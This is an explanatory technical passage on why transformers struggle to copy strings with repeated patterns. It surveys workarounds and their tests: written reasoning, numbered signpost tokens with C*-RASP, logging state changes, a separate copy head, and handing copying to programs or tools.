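Most of the proofs so far concern transformers that answer directly from plain text. Deployed models often reason in writing first, and developers can change the input or add parts to the network. Written reasoning doesn't remove the limit on copying by itself, because the model still has to copy and look things up as it reasons. Numbering every token in the input gets around the limit. A separate copy module made a 1.7-billion-parameter model much better at copying random text, but its designers did not test whether it can copy strings with repeated patterns. The simplest workaround is to have a program do the copying.

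### Why written reasoning needs copying

A natural way to work out parity is to go through the string and write, for each digit, whether the number of 1s so far is even (E) or odd (O). For 0010100, this gives E E O O E E E. To write the fifth letter, the model needs the fourth letter, which it has just written, and the fifth digit. How far back that digit is depends on the length of the string, so the model has to find its place among repeated symbols, just as in copying.

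Longer calculations also involve values that change. Kraus and colleagues study this with Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that read and rewrite symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. To simulate one in writing, a model must repeatedly find a particular cell and return its latest value. Finding the cell is hard for the same reason copying is, and returning its latest value is the flip-flop task.

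A C-RASP[pos] program that generates reasoning can still solve only problems in TC⁰, however much it writes. Bob now writes the reasoning, but he still needs only a short message of counts from Alice, and what he writes adds no information about the input. Kraus and colleagues also cite a proof that no C-RASP program can copy long strings with repetitions, even with written reasoning.

### Numbering the tokens

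Kraus and colleagues get around the copying obstacle by placing a unique signpost token after every token of the input. The string A B A C becomes A 1 B 2 A 3 C 4, where each number is a single token. The two A's no longer look the same, because one is next to a 1 and the other is next to a 3. To copy the string, a model looks for the signpost that follows the last one it wrote:

| Last signpost written | Signpost to find | Token before it | Output |
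|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | A | A 1 |
| 1 | 2 | B | B 2 |
| 2 | 3 | A | A 3 |
| 3 | 4 | C | C 4 |
| 4 | 5 | None | Stop |

The same method works for 300 b's, because the model stops when it finds no signpost 301. The output includes the signposts, so a program has to remove them afterwards.

C-RASP[pos] can't describe this method for strings of any length, because it allows only a fixed set of symbols. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (Sarrof, Du and colleagues, 2026) introduced C\*-RASP to handle plans that involve more objects than the plans in training. C\*-RASP adds a match operation, which checks whether the signposts near two positions are equal or differ by a fixed amount, such as one. A program can't refer to a particular signpost, so a rule that works for signposts 3 and 4 also works for 3,000 and 3,001.

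The impossibility proof for copying no longer applies, because Alice can't sort her positions into a fixed number of groups now that each position can match a different query.

### Counting changes to find the latest value

Signposts identify the cell, but the model still has to find the cell's latest value. If the reasoning records only new values, counting how often each value appears can't determine the latest one, because logs such as "1, 1, 0" and "1, 0, 1" contain the same values but end differently.

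Kraus and colleagues therefore record each change together with the old value, and only when the value actually changes. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the log contains the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1:

| Value | At the start | Changes to it | Changes from it | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The current value is the one with a balance of 1, regardless of the order in which the model reads the log, because a cell must lose a value before it can gain that value again. Sarrof and colleagues found the same distinction in checking plans. Counting is enough to determine the current state if every action changes something. But if an action can add a ball to a bag that already contains it, the model may need to find the last relevant action, as in the flip-flop task.

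Kraus and colleagues proved that a C\*-RASP program can use signposts and logged changes to simulate any Turing machine. For a machine with one tape, the reasoning takes four tokens per step: the machine's state, the signpost of the current cell, a separator and the change. The theorem by Sarrof and colleagues then guarantees that an idealized learner will generalize to longer inputs. This learner resembles the one for C-RASP[pos], but its restrictions also apply to signposts, so attention between two signposts can depend only on the difference between their numbers.

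The proof assumes unlimited position markers, but a model with a context window of *N* tokens needs only about *N*/2. The model must train on all of them, even if its training strings are short. Kraus and colleagues did this by starting the numbering at a random point in each example, so a short string might have markers 41 to 50. The length a model can handle depends partly on how many markers it has learned.

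The position markers also have to be in the input from the start, because a model that wrote a numbered version of a plain string itself would have to copy the string to do so. A program can easily add the numbers beforehand, but this changes the input and leaves the limit on copying plain strings in place.

### Tests at up to twice the training length

Kraus and colleagues tested these formats by training six-layer transformers with 25 million parameters and absolute positional encodings on three reasoning tasks: parity, evaluating true-or-false formulas, and tracking five objects through a series of swaps. They trained on lengths up to 30 in one set of experiments and 50 in another, and tested on lengths up to twice that. Length is the number of digits for parity, literals and operators for formulas, and swaps for object tracking.

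| Task | Change in format | Result after training on lengths up to 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | Log only changes | Generalized to 60, while the ordinary format failed |
| Formulas | Signposts | Much better than the ordinary format |
| Swaps | Signposts | Generalized to about 1.7 times the training length |
| Swaps | Signposts and logged changes | Better than signposts alone |

Training on lengths up to 50 gave similar results for parity and formulas. On swaps, only one run generalized, and Kraus and colleagues suspect the models needed more training. They reported the best three runs for each format, chosen partly by accuracy on longer inputs, so the results show what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

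The parity result doesn't depend on signposts. For 0010100, the new format shortens the reasoning to E O E. The model only has to alternate the two letters until it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input, which it can do by counting, without finding its place in the string. Changing the reasoning format can therefore be enough when a task doesn't require copying.

The formula result is harder to interpret because the signposts also specify the order of evaluation and which results each operator needs. Some of the improvement may come from this extra information rather than from the unique tokens.

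Kraus and colleagues found more direct evidence about copying by classifying the first mistake in each piece of reasoning, using a version of the swap task with only two kinds of object. Signposts substantially reduced errors in which the model copied the wrong swap. At longer lengths, most of the remaining errors were failures to update the objects correctly, and logging changes kept these rare. Signposts and logging each reduced the kind of error the theory predicted.

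They also prompted Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B with ordinary numbers as position markers. The numbers generally improved results on formulas and swaps, especially on longer problems. In another test, the models had to give the final values of variables in a short program without showing any reasoning, and they did much better when comments in the code recorded each change, such as "node_b: 1 -> 0". But writing those comments requires tracking the variables, so part of the task was already done.

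### A separate head for copying

Other researchers have changed the network instead. 2D-RoPE and value rotation improve how it represents position. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) add a second output layer that copies directly from the context.

The added copy head scores every position in the context, whereas the ordinary output layer scores every token in the vocabulary. The copy head computes a query from the final-layer vector at the last position and a key from the final-layer vector at each position, then applies a softmax over the positions. If a token occurs at several positions, its copy probability is the sum of their probabilities.

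The model combines the two sets of probabilities:

$$p=(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{vocabulary}}+\lambda\,p_{\text{copy}},\qquad \lambda=c(1-s)$$

Here $c$ is the probability that the ordinary output layer gives to a special "copy" token, which the model never outputs. The number $s$ is the share of the copy head's attention that goes to a sink, an extra option for when nothing in the context fits. If $c=0.9$ and $s=0.1$, the copy head gets 81% of the weight.

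Training uses only next-token prediction, with no labels for when or what to copy. The largest models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, in sequences of 4,096 tokens. Godey and Artzi trained matching models without the copy head for comparison.

Godey and Artzi attribute most of the copy head's benefit to better training. During training, the error signal passes back through the output layer, which connects a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens to much smaller vectors (576 numbers in the 135-million-parameter model). Over 99% of the signal's magnitude is lost there. The copy head gives the signal a second path. When they blocked the signal on that path, the small model kept only about a quarter of its improvement. In models that predict single bytes, where the vocabulary is smaller than the vectors, the copy head didn't help. So the head mainly seems to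 make copying easier to learn, rather than making new kinds of copying possible.

### Copying random tokens with fewer induction heads

In the copying test, each input was a sequence of random tokens, repeated once. Godey and Artzi measured the probability that the 1.7-billion-parameter models gave to each correct token in the repetition. Models with a copy head and at least some full-attention layers were nearly perfect at every length. Models without the copy head got worse as the sequences grew. With a sequence of 1,024 tokens, the ordinary full-attention model typically gave the correct token a probability of about one in a million, which is about a twentieth of the probability from a random guess over the vocabulary.

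This input fits within the training length, so the test doesn't measure length generalization. The part to copy also has little repetition, since 1,024 tokens drawn from 49,152 contain only about 11 matching pairs on average and almost no repeated two-token sequences. The task is therefore very close to copying unique tokens, which has a C-RASP[pos] program. The ordinary model's failure must have some other cause.

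On inputs of 128 tokens, Godey and Artzi also counted only four induction heads in the models with a copy head, compared with 13 to 15 in the ordinary models. They suggest that the copy head takes over the work of the induction heads. It can find the matching position and output the token there, so the rest of the network only needs to supply vectors that record what came before each token. The count excludes the copy head, which now does part of the copying. Unlike Veitsman and colleagues, they did not disable any heads to check which ones the copying depends on.

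### Repeated patterns and longer inputs

Godey and Artzi did not test copying on strings with repeated internal patterns. Their closest test used sequences of a single repeated symbol. With a vocabulary of about 512,000 symbols, a 135-million-parameter model without the copy head reached only 34% accuracy, while the version with the copy head solved the task. But the model only had to keep repeating the symbol, which appeared at every earlier position, and never had to stop.

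The copy head probably doesn't remove the theoretical limit on repeated tokens. It works like one more attention head whose values are the tokens themselves, so the Alice and Bob argument should still apply. If the rest of the network produces nearly identical vectors for two occurrences of a pattern, the copy head can't reliably choose between them.

A retrieval test shows more clearly how the copy head depends on the rest of the network. The models had to find a seven-digit number in filler text of 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, up to 16 times the training length. These are the average percentages of correct answers:

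| Attention in the main network | Without copy head | With copy head |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 49.7 | 54.8 |
| Mixture of full and 256-token windows | 58.2 | 83.6 |
| 256-token windows only | 14.3 | 99.4 |

The windowed model never attends across an unfamiliar distance, so its vectors probably remain reliable in long texts. The copy head adds no positional encoding of its own and can search those vectors at any distance. With full attention, both versions failed completely from 16,000 tokens onward. The copy head can therefore extend retrieval a long way, but only if the main network still works.

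This was also an easy kind of retrieval, with only one number to find. On the two hardest tests with several keys, every model scored below 10% at 4,000 tokens, with or without the copy head.

*When Copying Is Hard* (2026) describes another copying mechanism, CopyGen, which works while the model generates output. It decides separately when to start copying, how far to continue and when to stop. The separate stopping decision addresses a problem that Godey and Artzi did not test.

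### Letting a program copy the text

Running code, as Veitsman and colleagues suggest for long strings, avoids copying errors only if the program gets the data directly, for example from a file. If the model has to type the string into its code or a tool call, it is still copying. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tests this by telling two models to pass a sequence to a tool word for word. One was exact up to 420 items and then began leaving out whole blocks, while the other was exact up to 448 and then began duplicating content. Both limits were far below the models' context windows. Passing a reference to the stored sequence would avoid the problem, since the model would not have to reproduce it.

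Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* discusses the same problem in models that use MCP, a standard way of connecting them to outside software and data. If a model fetches a meeting transcript and adds it to a customer record, the whole transcript may pass through the model twice. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and Anthropic warns that models may make more copying mistakes with large documents. Code can move the transcript directly, although Anthropic does not report how many errors this prevents. The model still has to choose the right file or passage, so it may face a retrieval problem.
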